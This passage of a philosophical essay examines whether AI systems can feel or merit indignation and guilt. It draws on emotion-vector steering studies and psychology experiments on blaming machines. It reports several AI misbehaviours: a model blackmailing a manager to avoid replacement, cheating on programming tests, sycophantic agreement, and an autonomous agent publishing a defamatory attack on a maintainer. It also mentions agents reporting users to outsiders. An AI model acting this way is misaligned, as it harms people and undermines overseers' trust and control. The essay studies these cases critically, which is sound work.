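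Shoemaker's objection holds up better. If the southern desk had itself left Mrs Lunt without heating, it could give her an accurate account of her week, and its later actions might all be consistent with that account. But she may want whoever did this to know what that cold felt like. An unfeeling system can't give her that, but Keith can, which is one reason she might want him to apologise in person. She doesn't need that from those who rebuke Keith on her behalf, as long as they get the facts right, take her side, and don't drop the matter when it becomes a nuisance.

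## What present language models have that resembles indignation and guilt

The repairs desk that gave up its short waiting times on Mrs Lunt's behalf is imaginary. Studies of real language models have mostly examined one part of the desk's role at a time, such as whether excuses change a model's verdict or whether a model acts on what it finds. Work from 2025 and 2026 gives fairly good evidence that models recognise wrongs and respond to excuses. There is much less evidence that models hold on to a complaint, give anything up for it, or put right their own wrongs.

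### Finding an emotion inside a model

A language model turns each token it processes (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises over many layers. Researchers can treat a pattern in these activations as a direction, or vector. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors that correspond to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

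Researchers had a language model write short stories about a character who felt a particular emotion, without using the word for it. The stories covered 171 emotions, including "indignant", "resentful", "guilty" and "remorseful", with 1,200 stories for each. The researchers calculated the vector for guilt by averaging the model's activations over the guilt stories and subtracting the average over all the emotions. They then removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

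Researchers can measure how active such a vector is while the model reads or writes. They can also add it to the activations and see how the model's behavior changes, which is called steering. In one set of measurements, the anger vector became more active when a user described a coworker taking credit for months of work, as Graham did with Joan's study. The guilt vector became more active when a user said he had forgotten his mother's birthday, though neither message named the emotion.

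The steering experiments show that these vectors affect what the model does. In one test, the model played a company's email assistant. It learned that another system was about to replace it and that the manager in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the desperation vector at 5% of the usual size of the activations raised this to 72%, and adding the calm vector at the same strength lowered it to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of the model because the released one too often recognised the test.

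Anger had a less consistent effect. A little anger made blackmail more common, but a lot made the model announce the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. People do this sort of thing when they are angry enough. But the researchers had supplied the anger, so the experiment doesn't show that being wronged would have produced it.

The method also works on other models. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), steering changed the emotion that Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images, identified in a picture 47% of the time on average, but changed its judgement of gender only 2% of the time. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with prompting a model to simulate an emotion. A model prompted to be mildly afraid never gambled, whereas steering produced smaller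 and less reliable changes that looked more human. Steering towards anger tended to increase blame and punishment if the model reasoned before it answered, but the effect could weaken or reverse if it didn't.

None of this shows that a model feels anything, or even that the emotion represented is its own. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses the same emotion vectors for the user, the assistant and fictional characters. If the guilt vector is active while the model writes an apology, the model is using the concept of guilt, as it would when writing a letter from a remorseful character in a story.

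Sofroniew and colleagues nevertheless describe the model as having "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people influenced by an emotion and driven by internal representations of that emotion. They state that functional emotions do not imply any subjective experience. They also argue that the vectors matter even if the model is only playing a character, because the assistant that people talk to is itself such a character. These claims about the model come from its developer's own researchers. The steering results support the claims about behaviour but give no evidence either way about subjective experience.

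### Recognising a wrong and hearing the excuse

Indignation is a response to someone's disregard for another person. In one conversation that Sofroniew and colleagues examined, a user asked for help increasing play among young, lower-income customers of a mobile game who were already spending heavily on its chance-based features. The anger vector became active as the model reasoned about who would be harmed and how, and the model refused. This looks like a reaction on behalf of other people. But the researchers only observed this conversation, so the vector's activity may have contributed to the refusal or merely accompanied it.

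The evidence about excuses is better. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models a total of 7,639 questions about how responsible or blameworthy someone in a story was. The stories varied five factors: whether the person acted intentionally, acted freely, knew or should have known what would happen, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. Several of these roughly match Strawson's excuses, such as not knowing or having no alternative.

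In one story, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose. Workers are cleaning inside one of them. The general doesn't know this, but the platoon leader does, and he picks that building. The soldier who carries out the strike also knows, but is under orders. A model that based its judgments only on who caused the injuries, or only on who held the highest rank, would misjudge at least one of the three.

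The models partly agreed with human judgements, and larger models agreed more. For some of the models, Yu and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect each factor from the activations just before the model gave its verdict. If the probe could detect whether the person had known about the danger, for example, the researchers could push the activations towards "knew" or "did not know" and see whether the verdict changed. They compared the results with the effects of pushes in random directions.

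Probes could reliably detect some of the factors in the model's internal representations, and changing those representations moved the verdicts in the directions that psychological theories of blame predict. If changing the representation of what someone knew changes how much the model blames him, the verdict depends partly on the excuse itself. Matching human verdicts would not be enough to show this, because a model might do so by reacting to words like "accidentally".

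The questions were probably easier than those that come up in ordinary life, because Yu and colleagues kept only the ones on which two psychology experts gave the same answer. The researchers also asked for a verdict each time, and the model had only to choose between high, medium, low and none. So the study tested blame as a judgement, and didn't test whether a model would raise the matter if nobody asked.

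People usually have to make their own excuses. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models' verdicts change when the narrator of a story comments on his own conduct. Superficial rewording changed only 7.5% of verdicts, no more than they varied without it. But the models blamed the narrator more when he criticised himself, and they tended to do the same when he justified himself.

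This makes some sense, because people seldom confess to things they haven't done and often make excuses they aren't entitled to. But the model could misjudge someone who blames herself for everything, by accepting her account, or someone with a good excuse. If Keith really had been in hospital while somebody else used his login, he would have had to say so himself, and it would have sounded like self-justification.

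### Acting on the verdict

A model can judge someone responsible and not act on that judgment. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared models with people on medical cases involving patients' harmful behaviour. They agreed almost completely about how responsible the patients were, but the models did not act on their assessment. The models were also much less likely than people to describe a patient as at fault. In medicine this may be a virtue, since many people think doctors should treat patients according to need. But a model's rating of someone's responsibility is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat that person.

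AI agents, which can send emails and use other software, sometimes report wrongdoing to outsiders. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes earlier evaluations in which this happened. One of these evaluations, SnitchBench, measures how often an agent contacts government authorities or the media after it comes across evidence of great harm.

An indignant employee might do the same, but she would normally want to know first whether there was an innocent explanation, and she might confront her manager before writing to a newspaper. An agent that goes straight to the newspaper has imposed a sanction without seeking any acknowledgement of the wrong. Counting its emails also doesn't show whether it would have held back if the files had contained a good excuse. To find out, researchers would have to run the test both with and without the excuse.

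Indignant people also keep their distance. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) studied what models do when they can leave a conversation. In one version, a "well-being check" interrupted the conversation and let the model continue or leave for any reason, so a model that left did not necessarily blame anybody. The estimates of how often models would leave real conversations may also be up to four times too high. Some tests used conversations in which another model had written the earlier replies, and this seems to have made models more likely to leave.

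It is hard to say what a model loses by taking any of these actions. A model that leaves a conversation, for example, loses the rest of that conversation, which may have had no value to it.

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, then ranked the activities by its choices. Being trusted with something important ranked far above helping to defraud elderly people of their savings, with formatting tables somewhere in between. Steering with emotion vectors changed the rankings, so the choices depend partly on those vectors. A researcher could use such a ranking to test whether a model would drop a justified complaint in exchange for work it prefers. If it always did, the complaint would have little weight in its choices.

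### Keeping hold of a complaint

Helen stayed angry with Keith for a week, through dozens of other jobs. In the conversation about the mobile game, the anger vector was less active by the time the model refused, and much less active in its closing offer of more help. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that refusing may have resolved the tension. But the user had not apologised or withdrawn the plan. If Helen had calmed down as soon as she told Keith no, we would think she had been more uncomfortable than indignant.

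In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, both people and models rated patients as less responsible if they had stopped the harmful behaviour after their diagnosis, and some models lowered certain ratings considerably more than people did. This resembles how indignation subsides when a wrongdoer reforms, though no one in these cases had to apologise.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for an emotional state that a character keeps throughout a conversation, even when the conversation is about something else. They trained a probe on dialogues between characters with known emotions. The probe correctly identified characters' hidden emotions 76% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded mostly to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers doubted that it detected a general representation. The emotion vectors themselves represent whichever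 emotion is relevant to the next few words.

A model can still recover the wrong and the reaction whenever they become relevant, because it can consult everything earlier in the conversation each time it produces a word. Helen does something similar when Keith's name comes up after an hour of thinking about boilers. The important difference is that she sometimes remembers the matter unprompted. The experiments described here do not test whether a model would do so if it had a lot of other work to do.

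A model's complaint can outlast the conversation only if the model keeps a record of it. Some systems write notes to a file and read them at the start of the next session, but anyone with access to the file can delete them.

Training may shorten it further. Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it to be a good assistant. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this second stage made vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active just before the model replied, and made "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate" less active. Less spite is welcome, but some obstinacy keeps a person from dropping a justified complaint as soon as the wrongdoer is charming about it.

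Friendliness can have the same effect. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards happiness, calm or love, it agreed with users more readily, including when they were wrong. One user believed that his paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggested that he seal a dated painting in front of a witness and wait. When steered towards love, it called his ability "a profound gift". Steering away from these emotions made Claude less compliant but harsher.

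Sofroniew and colleagues would like developers to train models that can disagree honestly and still be kind. They also warn that if developers penalise models for showing negative emotions, the models may learn to hide the underlying states instead of losing them. This worry is more plausible given one of their results, in which adding desperation made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks even though its writing showed no visible emotion.

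### Guilt and apology

Those programming tasks are also relevant to guilt. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all, so it could either admit this or cheat. As Sofroniew and colleagues raised the desperation vector from strongly negative to strongly positive, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%.

In a run where researchers had altered the model's activations to suppress calm, the model wondered whether it was "supposed to CHEAT", wrote code that recognised the pattern in the test data, and celebrated when the tests passed. Guilt would have kept the model's attention on the fault and moved it to tell the user. The model celebrated even though it had described what it was doing as cheating. We shouldn't make too much of one run under these conditions, but it does show that a model can recognise a fault without being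 troubled by it.

In the blackmail test, the model showed something closer to a conscience. Even when the unsteered model chose blackmail, it usually expressed some ethical concern. When Sofroniew and colleagues suppressed the nervousness vector, it blackmailed more often and expressed few reservations. In one run it argued that exposing infidelity would help to preserve marriages. So a state resembling nervousness seems to hold the model back, as the prospect of guilt holds people back. But this evidence concerns what happens before a wrong, and guilt has most of its effects afterwards.

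Another of the experiments happened to include the test that Priya could have given her transcriber, in which a user reproaches the model for something it has not done. The user complained that Claude's last response had been completely unhelpful, but this is the first message in the conversation as Sofroniew and colleagues print it, so there was no last response. Claude began by thanking the user for being direct and adding, "You're right to call that out". The printed reply breaks off after 20 tokens, and Claude may have gone on to ask which response the user meant, but it had already accepted the criticism.

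None of these studies tests whether a model's apology predicts a change in its behaviour. Within a conversation, the apology stays in the model's context and might affect later replies, but the user's correction stays there too and might have the same effect on its own. Researchers could separate the two by correcting a model in many conversations, setting it a similar task later in each, and comparing the results where it apologised with those where it only fixed the mistake. After the conversation ends, any change in a model without a memory file must come from its developer or from a user who explains the problem again.

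### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to the library, and he rejected it. Matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for new programmers, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it himself.

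Willison (2026) records the agent's response, "Judge the code, not the coder", which linked to an article it had published about Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that the agent had researched his past contributions and accused him of hypocrisy, prejudice and insecurity, partly based on invented details. The agent published a second article advising readers to fight back against discrimination. It later apologised and continued submitting code to other projects.

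The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents unsupervised. The agent's operator came forward anonymously, and the AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) includes the operator's account and the file that set the agent's personality. The operator says they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it was published. The table compares what the agent did with instructions that might explain it.

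| Part of the role | What the agent did | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | It treated the rejection as prejudice against AI | The file called it important, and a "God" of scientific programming |
| Excuses | Its article ignored the reasons for the rejection | The file told it not to stand down when it was right |
| Attention | It wrote a second article about the dispute | The operator wanted it to blog frequently about its work |
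| Action | It published a personal attack | The file told it to have strong opinions and "call things out" |
| Acknowledgement | It demanded that maintainers judge code on its merits | The file told it to push back |
| End | It apologised, although Shambaugh had conceded nothing | The operator told it to act more professionally |

The agent was complaining about its own treatment, so its reaction resembled resentment more than indignation. It did worst at considering excuses. A maintainer who keeps an easy task for beginners shows no ill will towards anyone, and the agent could have asked him for his reasons before deciding that he felt threatened. The accusation still persuaded some people. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side.

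The instructions explain much about the attack but did not require it. The same file included an instruction not to be an "asshole", and nothing in it mentioned retaliation. Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent had acted without direction, 20% likely that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% likely that there was no agent. Shambaugh also worked out from the activity record that the attack came eight hours into 59 hours of almost continuous work, which suggests that no human was doing the writing.

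It is unclear who wrote the instructions, because the agent could edit the file and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. If the agent added that line, its combativeness was partly its own doing, though it was following another instruction when it revised the file. Nobody can check whether anything like the anger vector was active. The operator also kept switching between models from different companies, so several models may have contributed to what looked like one agent with a grievance.

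The apology is just as hard to interpret. The agent made no further attacks, which counts in its favour. But the original article stayed online after the apology, and taking it down would have been the most obvious way to make amends.

The operator's advice gives another reason for doubt. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator replied only that "you should act more professional". The agent later mentioned advice to work things out with maintainers and not to waste tokens on arguments. None of this gave it a reason to think it had wronged Shambaugh. If the apology was a response to the advice, the agent changed its manner because its behaviour was causing trouble, much like the clerk who became vague about deadlines. It might instead have reconsidered after people explained why Shambaugh had rejected the code. The published record isn't enough to tell which.

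In a later comment, which Shambaugh found confused, the agent argued that an operator is not like an employer. An employer can warn or dismiss someone who behaves badly, it wrote, but an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its instructions. The operator could also have switched the agent off, but the comment is fairly accurate about memory. According to the file, the agent would "wake up fresh" in each session and its files were its memory. So unless it recorded what it had done to Shambaugh and why that was wrong, it would start the next session unaware that it had anything to apologise for, and the line about not standing down would still be in place.

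## How people react when machines are blamed and when machines blame

People reacted to the agent that attacked Shambaugh, whatever was going on inside it, and some took its side. Such reactions matter to anyone who follows Strawson, because he tried to understand responsibility by looking at how people treat one another. Psychologists have asked people to rate how much blame a machine in a short story deserves. More recently, de Ruiter interviewed people who talk to a machine every day and often have strong feelings about it.

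### Experiments on blaming machines

The earlier experiments were about machines that participants could not argue with, so they are now partly out of date. They still showed that people will blame a machine, at least on a questionnaire, and they give some idea of why.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people in the United States about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a dry season left many people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

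Participants thought the action about equally wrong whether a person, a company or a robot had done it. Their judgment of wrongness depended on whether Jarvis knew. Ignorance also reduced blame, so participants accepted it as an excuse for the robot, as Strawson says we do for people. They were as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that the employee did, even when they could choose the more cautious phrase "had information".

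Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee, but they blamed the robot less than either when people fell ill. Oddly, when the robot knew about the pollution, they blamed it less if people fell ill than if rain prevented any harm, though this difference only just reached statistical significance. Stuart and Kneer suggest, as one of several explanations, that once somebody is hurt, people look for a human being who is really responsible.

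In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three experiments with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, an AI system rejects Taylor for a job as a software developer. In the other two, a hospital's AI system decides that Taylor is not an urgent case, and after an eight-hour wait Taylor either gets some medication or dies. The system gives no reason, an ordinary reason or a discriminatory one, such as Taylor being a woman. Participants rated how much blame the system, its developer and its user (the employer or the hospital) deserved.

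A discriminatory reason made participants blame the developer more, and the user somewhat more, but it barely changed how much they blamed the system. This is surprising if participants were reacting to the machine as they would to a person, because a recruiter who said he had rejected Taylor for being a woman would have shown the sort of disregard that people resent. Participants seem to have treated the stated reason as evidence about the developer's attitude to women, not the machine's.

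Lima and colleagues also asked participants to explain their ratings of the system. In 417 of the 993 explanations they analysed, the participant blamed the machine or stressed its part in the decision, while in 174 the participant rejected the idea of blaming a machine. Many others mentioned the programming or the people using the system, and one explanation could fall into several categories. Participants who stressed the machine's part blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans, whereas those who rejected the idea of blaming it gave it almost no blame.

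A statistical model that included these categories accounted for about 44% of the variation in blame for the system, compared with about 3% without them. Some of this increase was inevitable, since "the system is to blame" nearly restates a high blame rating. But the split still shows that people, like philosophers, disagree about whether a machine is the kind of thing one can blame.

Lima and colleagues found that participants who stressed the machine's role blamed its developer slightly more rather than less. The difference was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. These participants may have thought of the system and its developer as one, or blamed the developer as they would blame a supervisor for a subordinate's conduct.

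In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo reached a partly different conclusion, using data collected in early 2022. In the first of three studies, 180 participants read about incidents such as photo software labelling a man's African American friends as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. The more of a mind they saw in the AI, the more responsibility they gave it and the less they gave the company.

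Joo then tried to make an AI seem to have a mind. Some participants read about a nameless AI that ranked medical workers for vaccination. Others read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who enjoyed hiking, had a dog and liked *Star Wars*. Participants blamed Tay more than the nameless AI. But this time they rated each party separately, and those who read about Tay did not blame anyone else significantly less.

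In the last study, 101 participants again divided 100% of the blame. They assigned more to the AI and less to the company when the AI was more humanlike, but both differences were significant only on one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. Because the shares had to add up to 100%, any increase in the AI's share also had to reduce someone else's. The study is therefore weak evidence that a company can escape blame by giving its software a personality, and participants still blamed the company more than the AI.

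### Sharing responsibility with a machine

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how working with an AI system affects the responsibility people assign to a human. About 1,800 participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. One member was human, and the other was either a second person or an AI system. Participants were not told which member had caused the mistake. They divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant an even split and higher numbers meant more responsibility for the human member. In some versions, they imagined being that person.

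| Experiment | Person rated | Average rating when paired with a human | Average rating when paired with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant | 41 | 48 |
| 2, serious mistake | An employee | 51 | About 65 |
| 2, filing mistake | An employee | 54 | 65 |
| 3 | The participant | 48 | 59 |
| 4 | The participant | 45 | 56 |
| 4 | An employee | 55 | 64 |

In every comparison, participants gave the human more responsibility when the partner was an AI, even when they were that human. Joo cites seemingly conflicting research by Dong and Bocian, in which people held AI responsible for their own misdeeds but not for other people's. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because participants in the fourth experiment who worked with an AI still took less responsibility than they gave to an employee in the same position.

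Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI system as having less autonomy, meaning less freedom to act on its own in its job. In the second experiment, perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect, but how much of a mind participants saw in the AI did not explain it. That need not contradict Joo, since people can think a clerk very intelligent and still excuse him because he had to follow instructions. However, the experiments had no preregistered plan, and participants only imagined the job.

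All these experiments measured people's judgments, and a participant can rate a machine 5 out of 6 for blame without feeling anything. Joo found that participants blamed Tay more than the nameless AI but liked and trusted the two about equally. On Wallace's theory, they might have been holding the machine responsible without blaming it. To find out whether people resent machines, one has to look at people who deal with them more.

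### People with AI companions

De Ruiter interviewed eleven people who regarded an AI companion as an important part of their lives. Six used Replika, an AI companion app, and five used ChatGPT. Eight described the relationship as romantic and three as a friendship. Each gave two interviews, three to eight weeks apart, between June and October 2025.

Most users started with an objective attitude, treating the companion as an interesting piece of technology. They moved towards the participant attitude as it seemed to take an interest in them. Tim (all names are pseudonyms) said that "it" functioned well, and in the next sentence spoke of his deep affection for "her". But he also called the relationship the perfect solution for his situation, and most people would not describe a partner they loved that way.

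Chloe's AI companion once said something that hurt her. She could have pressed a button to get a different answer, but she asked it whether it really saw her that way. In Strawson's terms, she began to quarrel with the companion rather than handle it by pressing the button.

Other users returned to the objective attitude when something went wrong. Georgia sometimes got angry with her companion for telling her untrue things. She then exempted it from the demand for honesty, reminding herself that its main goal was to strengthen their relationship and deciding the problem was hers for forgetting this.

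Sabrina said she was more "forgiving" when her AI companion forgot something than when her husband did. She thought her husband forgot because he hadn't been paying attention, whereas the companion forgot because OpenAI had made it forget between conversations. As de Ruiter points out, someone who forgives still believes that the other person did wrong. Sabrina did not believe this of the companion, so she was excusing it rather than forgiving it.

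Users rarely mentioned forgiveness, probably because those who know something about the software can find a technical explanation for almost any failure, which leaves nothing to forgive. They rarely mentioned gratitude either. Adele, recalling a time when her companion had pushed for something she disliked, said, "You're here to make me happy".

Guilt was more common. John felt guilty about falling asleep before telling his companion about his day. Lisa, who thought of ChatGPT as a friend, felt guilty when she ordered it to summarise an article and didn't thank it because she was saving her limited number of messages. Chloe apologised to her companion the day after coaxing it into an erotic conversation against the app's restrictions.

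One explanation is that these users were playing make-believe and felt guilty the way a reader might feel sad about a character in a novel. Another is that they were worried about what kind of people they were. Lisa did compare her behaviour with how she would treat a friend. De Ruiter thinks neither explanation is complete. Lisa tried to reassure herself that ChatGPT "really won't feel that bad", which suggests she was worried about ChatGPT as well as herself. De Ruiter prefers the philosopher Don Ihde's term "quasi-other" for something people experience as more than an object but less than another person.

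Someone who feels guilty towards another person usually thinks that person could fairly complain. So Lisa and Chloe were, at least for a moment, treating the machine as someone with a claim on them. That does not mean they had wronged it. Developers design AI companions to bring out such feelings, and guilt like John's about missing an evening conversation would help a company sell subscriptions.

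A study of eleven people is too small to show how common these reactions are. Participants had to regard their companion as important, nine had responded to calls for participants on social media, and some took part because they wanted to share positive experiences. The interviewer asked directly whether they ever felt guilty towards the companion, so it is unclear how many would have mentioned guilt unprompted. Because users mostly talked to their companions alone, the interviews contain little about indignation on behalf of others.

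### Machines that accuse and refuse

A machine can offend people even without a human voice. Elizabeth Cargile Williams, on the Blog of the APA, describes being incensed by a supermarket checkout that gets the weight of the shopping wrong and locks until an attendant has checked for unpaid goods. The annoyance comes partly from the lost time and partly from the suggestion of theft. Williams thinks such checkouts reflect the company's interest in preventing losses, so the shop may be the real source of the insult.

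Research on robots gives some idea of how people respond when a machine assigns blame or refuses an order. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) summarises a study in which people preferred robots that took the blame for a mistake to robots that blamed the person or the team. In another study, men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but did not like female robots that did so. Adolescents liked a female robot less when it expressed negative emotions, but liked a male robot more when it did. Joo also cites research by Yam and colleagues in which workers were more spiteful towards robot supervisors that seemed more human.

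The results about male and female robots suggest that people do not judge a machine's reproach only on its merits, since the same refusal can seem admirable from one robot and irritating from another. Stedtler and Leventi connect this with the philosopher Kate Manne's argument that reactive attitudes often serve to police the behaviour of less powerful groups rather than to respond to wrongs.

These studies mostly measured what people liked, but people can dislike a correction and still accept it. The interviews suggest that a companion's complaints can have some effect on users. Emma said her body reacted when her companion yelled or sounded hurt. When Chloe wondered why she had not just replaced her companion's hurtful answer, the companion suggested she hadn't because she loved it, and she agreed.

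But a loud or wounded voice may upset people whether or not the complaint is fair. A researcher could test this by having a chatbot accuse people, in the same tone, of something they had done and something they had not. If people apologised equally often in both cases, they would be soothing the chatbot. If they apologised mainly when the accusation was true and went on to put things right, they would be treating it as a critic. Compliance alone would be weak evidence that they saw it as a critic, since drivers also slow down for a sign that flashes their speed.

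### Rebera on victims who cannot make sense of harm

*Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (Rebera, 2024) starts from the way victims of serious harm adjust their resentment as they learn more. If a driver knocks you off your bicycle, you may be furious until you hear that he had a heart attack at the wheel. If you learn instead that he was texting, you will probably stay angry, and with better reason. Either way, working out what to feel is part of how you come to understand what happened.

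Rebera's argument can be set out like this:

1. Victims make sense of a harm partly by sustaining or withdrawing their reactive attitudes as they learn about the actions, motives, status and character of those involved.
2. AI agents can disrupt this process, because it is unclear whether they are proper objects of such attitudes.
3. A victim who cannot complete the process may be unable to make sense of what happened.
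4. This is a further harm, in addition to the original one.

Rebera calls the further harm "hermeneutic", meaning it concerns interpretation. In an example de Ruiter discusses, a self-driving car hits someone, who naturally gets angry with the driver and then learns there was none. Resenting the car seems out of place, although in some sense the car chose what to do. The victim can resent the designers, but they only allowed the accident to happen.

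Someone hit by a self-driving car may wonder whether it had reasons for what it did, because it compared possible courses of action and may even be able to explain its choice. Victims of a rockfall don't face that question, so even if they recover without finding anyone to resent, the car's victims might not. The confusion can also persist after philosophers have settled the matter. Rebera thinks it can harm victims even if a human being is responsible, and proof that the manufacturer was to blame might not change how the accident seemed to the victim.

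Joo recounts a case in which the victims did not seem disoriented. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave early doses of the COVID-19 vaccine to only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians, and its leaders apologised but attributed the mistake to a "very complex" algorithm. Protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks" and held signs saying they did not trust "them". They seem to have had no trouble being angry with both the algorithm and the leaders, and it helped that the leaders were there to confront.

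The experiments give Rebera only indirect support. If Stuart and Kneer are right that people look for a responsible human once somebody is hurt, a victim who can't find one may well be at a loss. The participants who told Lima and colleagues that nobody can blame a machine sound sure of it, but they had only read about Taylor's death. Georgia had a real grievance and dealt with it by blaming herself. That did her little harm, but it would be a bad way for an injured cyclist to make sense of a crash.

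### What evidence about practice can establish

If nearly everyone came to blame AI systems as readily as they blame people, they could be mistaken. But if the practice of blaming sets the criteria for responsibility, those criteria could have changed to include machines. Reactions to AI companions are especially poor evidence that machines have the capacities that make resentment fitting, because developers design the companions to produce such reactions.

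Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think much of the debate about AI and responsibility is over how much weight a theory should give to the reactive attitudes. Stuart and Kneer, who give them a lot of weight, argue that if people generally come to blame machines, the blame will eventually gain moral and legal significance, even if it began as a mistake.

This is plausible as a prediction about the law. But courts in medieval Europe sometimes tried pigs for killing children, which gave the pigs' supposed guilt legal significance without making them guilty. Stedtler and Leventi use *Huckleberry Finn* to make a related point about people. Huck should return his friend Jim to slavery according to the morality of his time, but he feels that this would be wrong. A survey of his neighbours would have found overwhelming support for blaming him if he helped Jim escape.

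Someone who thinks practice supplies the criteria can agree that the neighbours were wrong, because a practice includes standards that people can use to criticise what they do. The experiments are more useful as evidence about these standards than as a count of who blames whom. They suggest that people care whether a machine knew what it was doing, whether it has a mind and how freely it could act.

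People can misapply their own standards. An AI that really enjoyed hiking would have a mind, but Joo's participants do not seem to have believed this about Tay. They rated its mind at only 3.0 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.3 for the nameless AI. Yet the description led them to blame Tay more. Any company can write such a description without changing how its software works, so even someone who thinks practice supplies the criteria has reason to discount such blame.

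People also do not currently share a single practice of holding machines accountable. Many participants in the experiments blame machines, while others think blaming them is a mistake. Parliament questioned OpenAI, not the agent, about the Medicare files. Even people who love their AI companions tend to excuse them or make allowances for them.

Williams proposes that anger at machines belongs to a third stance, between the objective and participant attitudes. People who take this stance evaluate a machine's conduct and have feelings about it, but do not hold it responsible, because it cannot reason with them about the norms they share. Williams wrote this about ChatGPT in early 2023, and current models can discuss norms much better, but the account still describes Georgia and Sabrina fairly accurately.

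If most people settled into that stance, the practice would have changed without admitting machines to moral accountability. People would get angry with machines, and sometimes feel guilty towards them, but would not expect them to answer for anything. If Sabrina thought her companion should have remembered what she told it, said so, and then forgave it, that would be a clearer sign that machines had been admitted.
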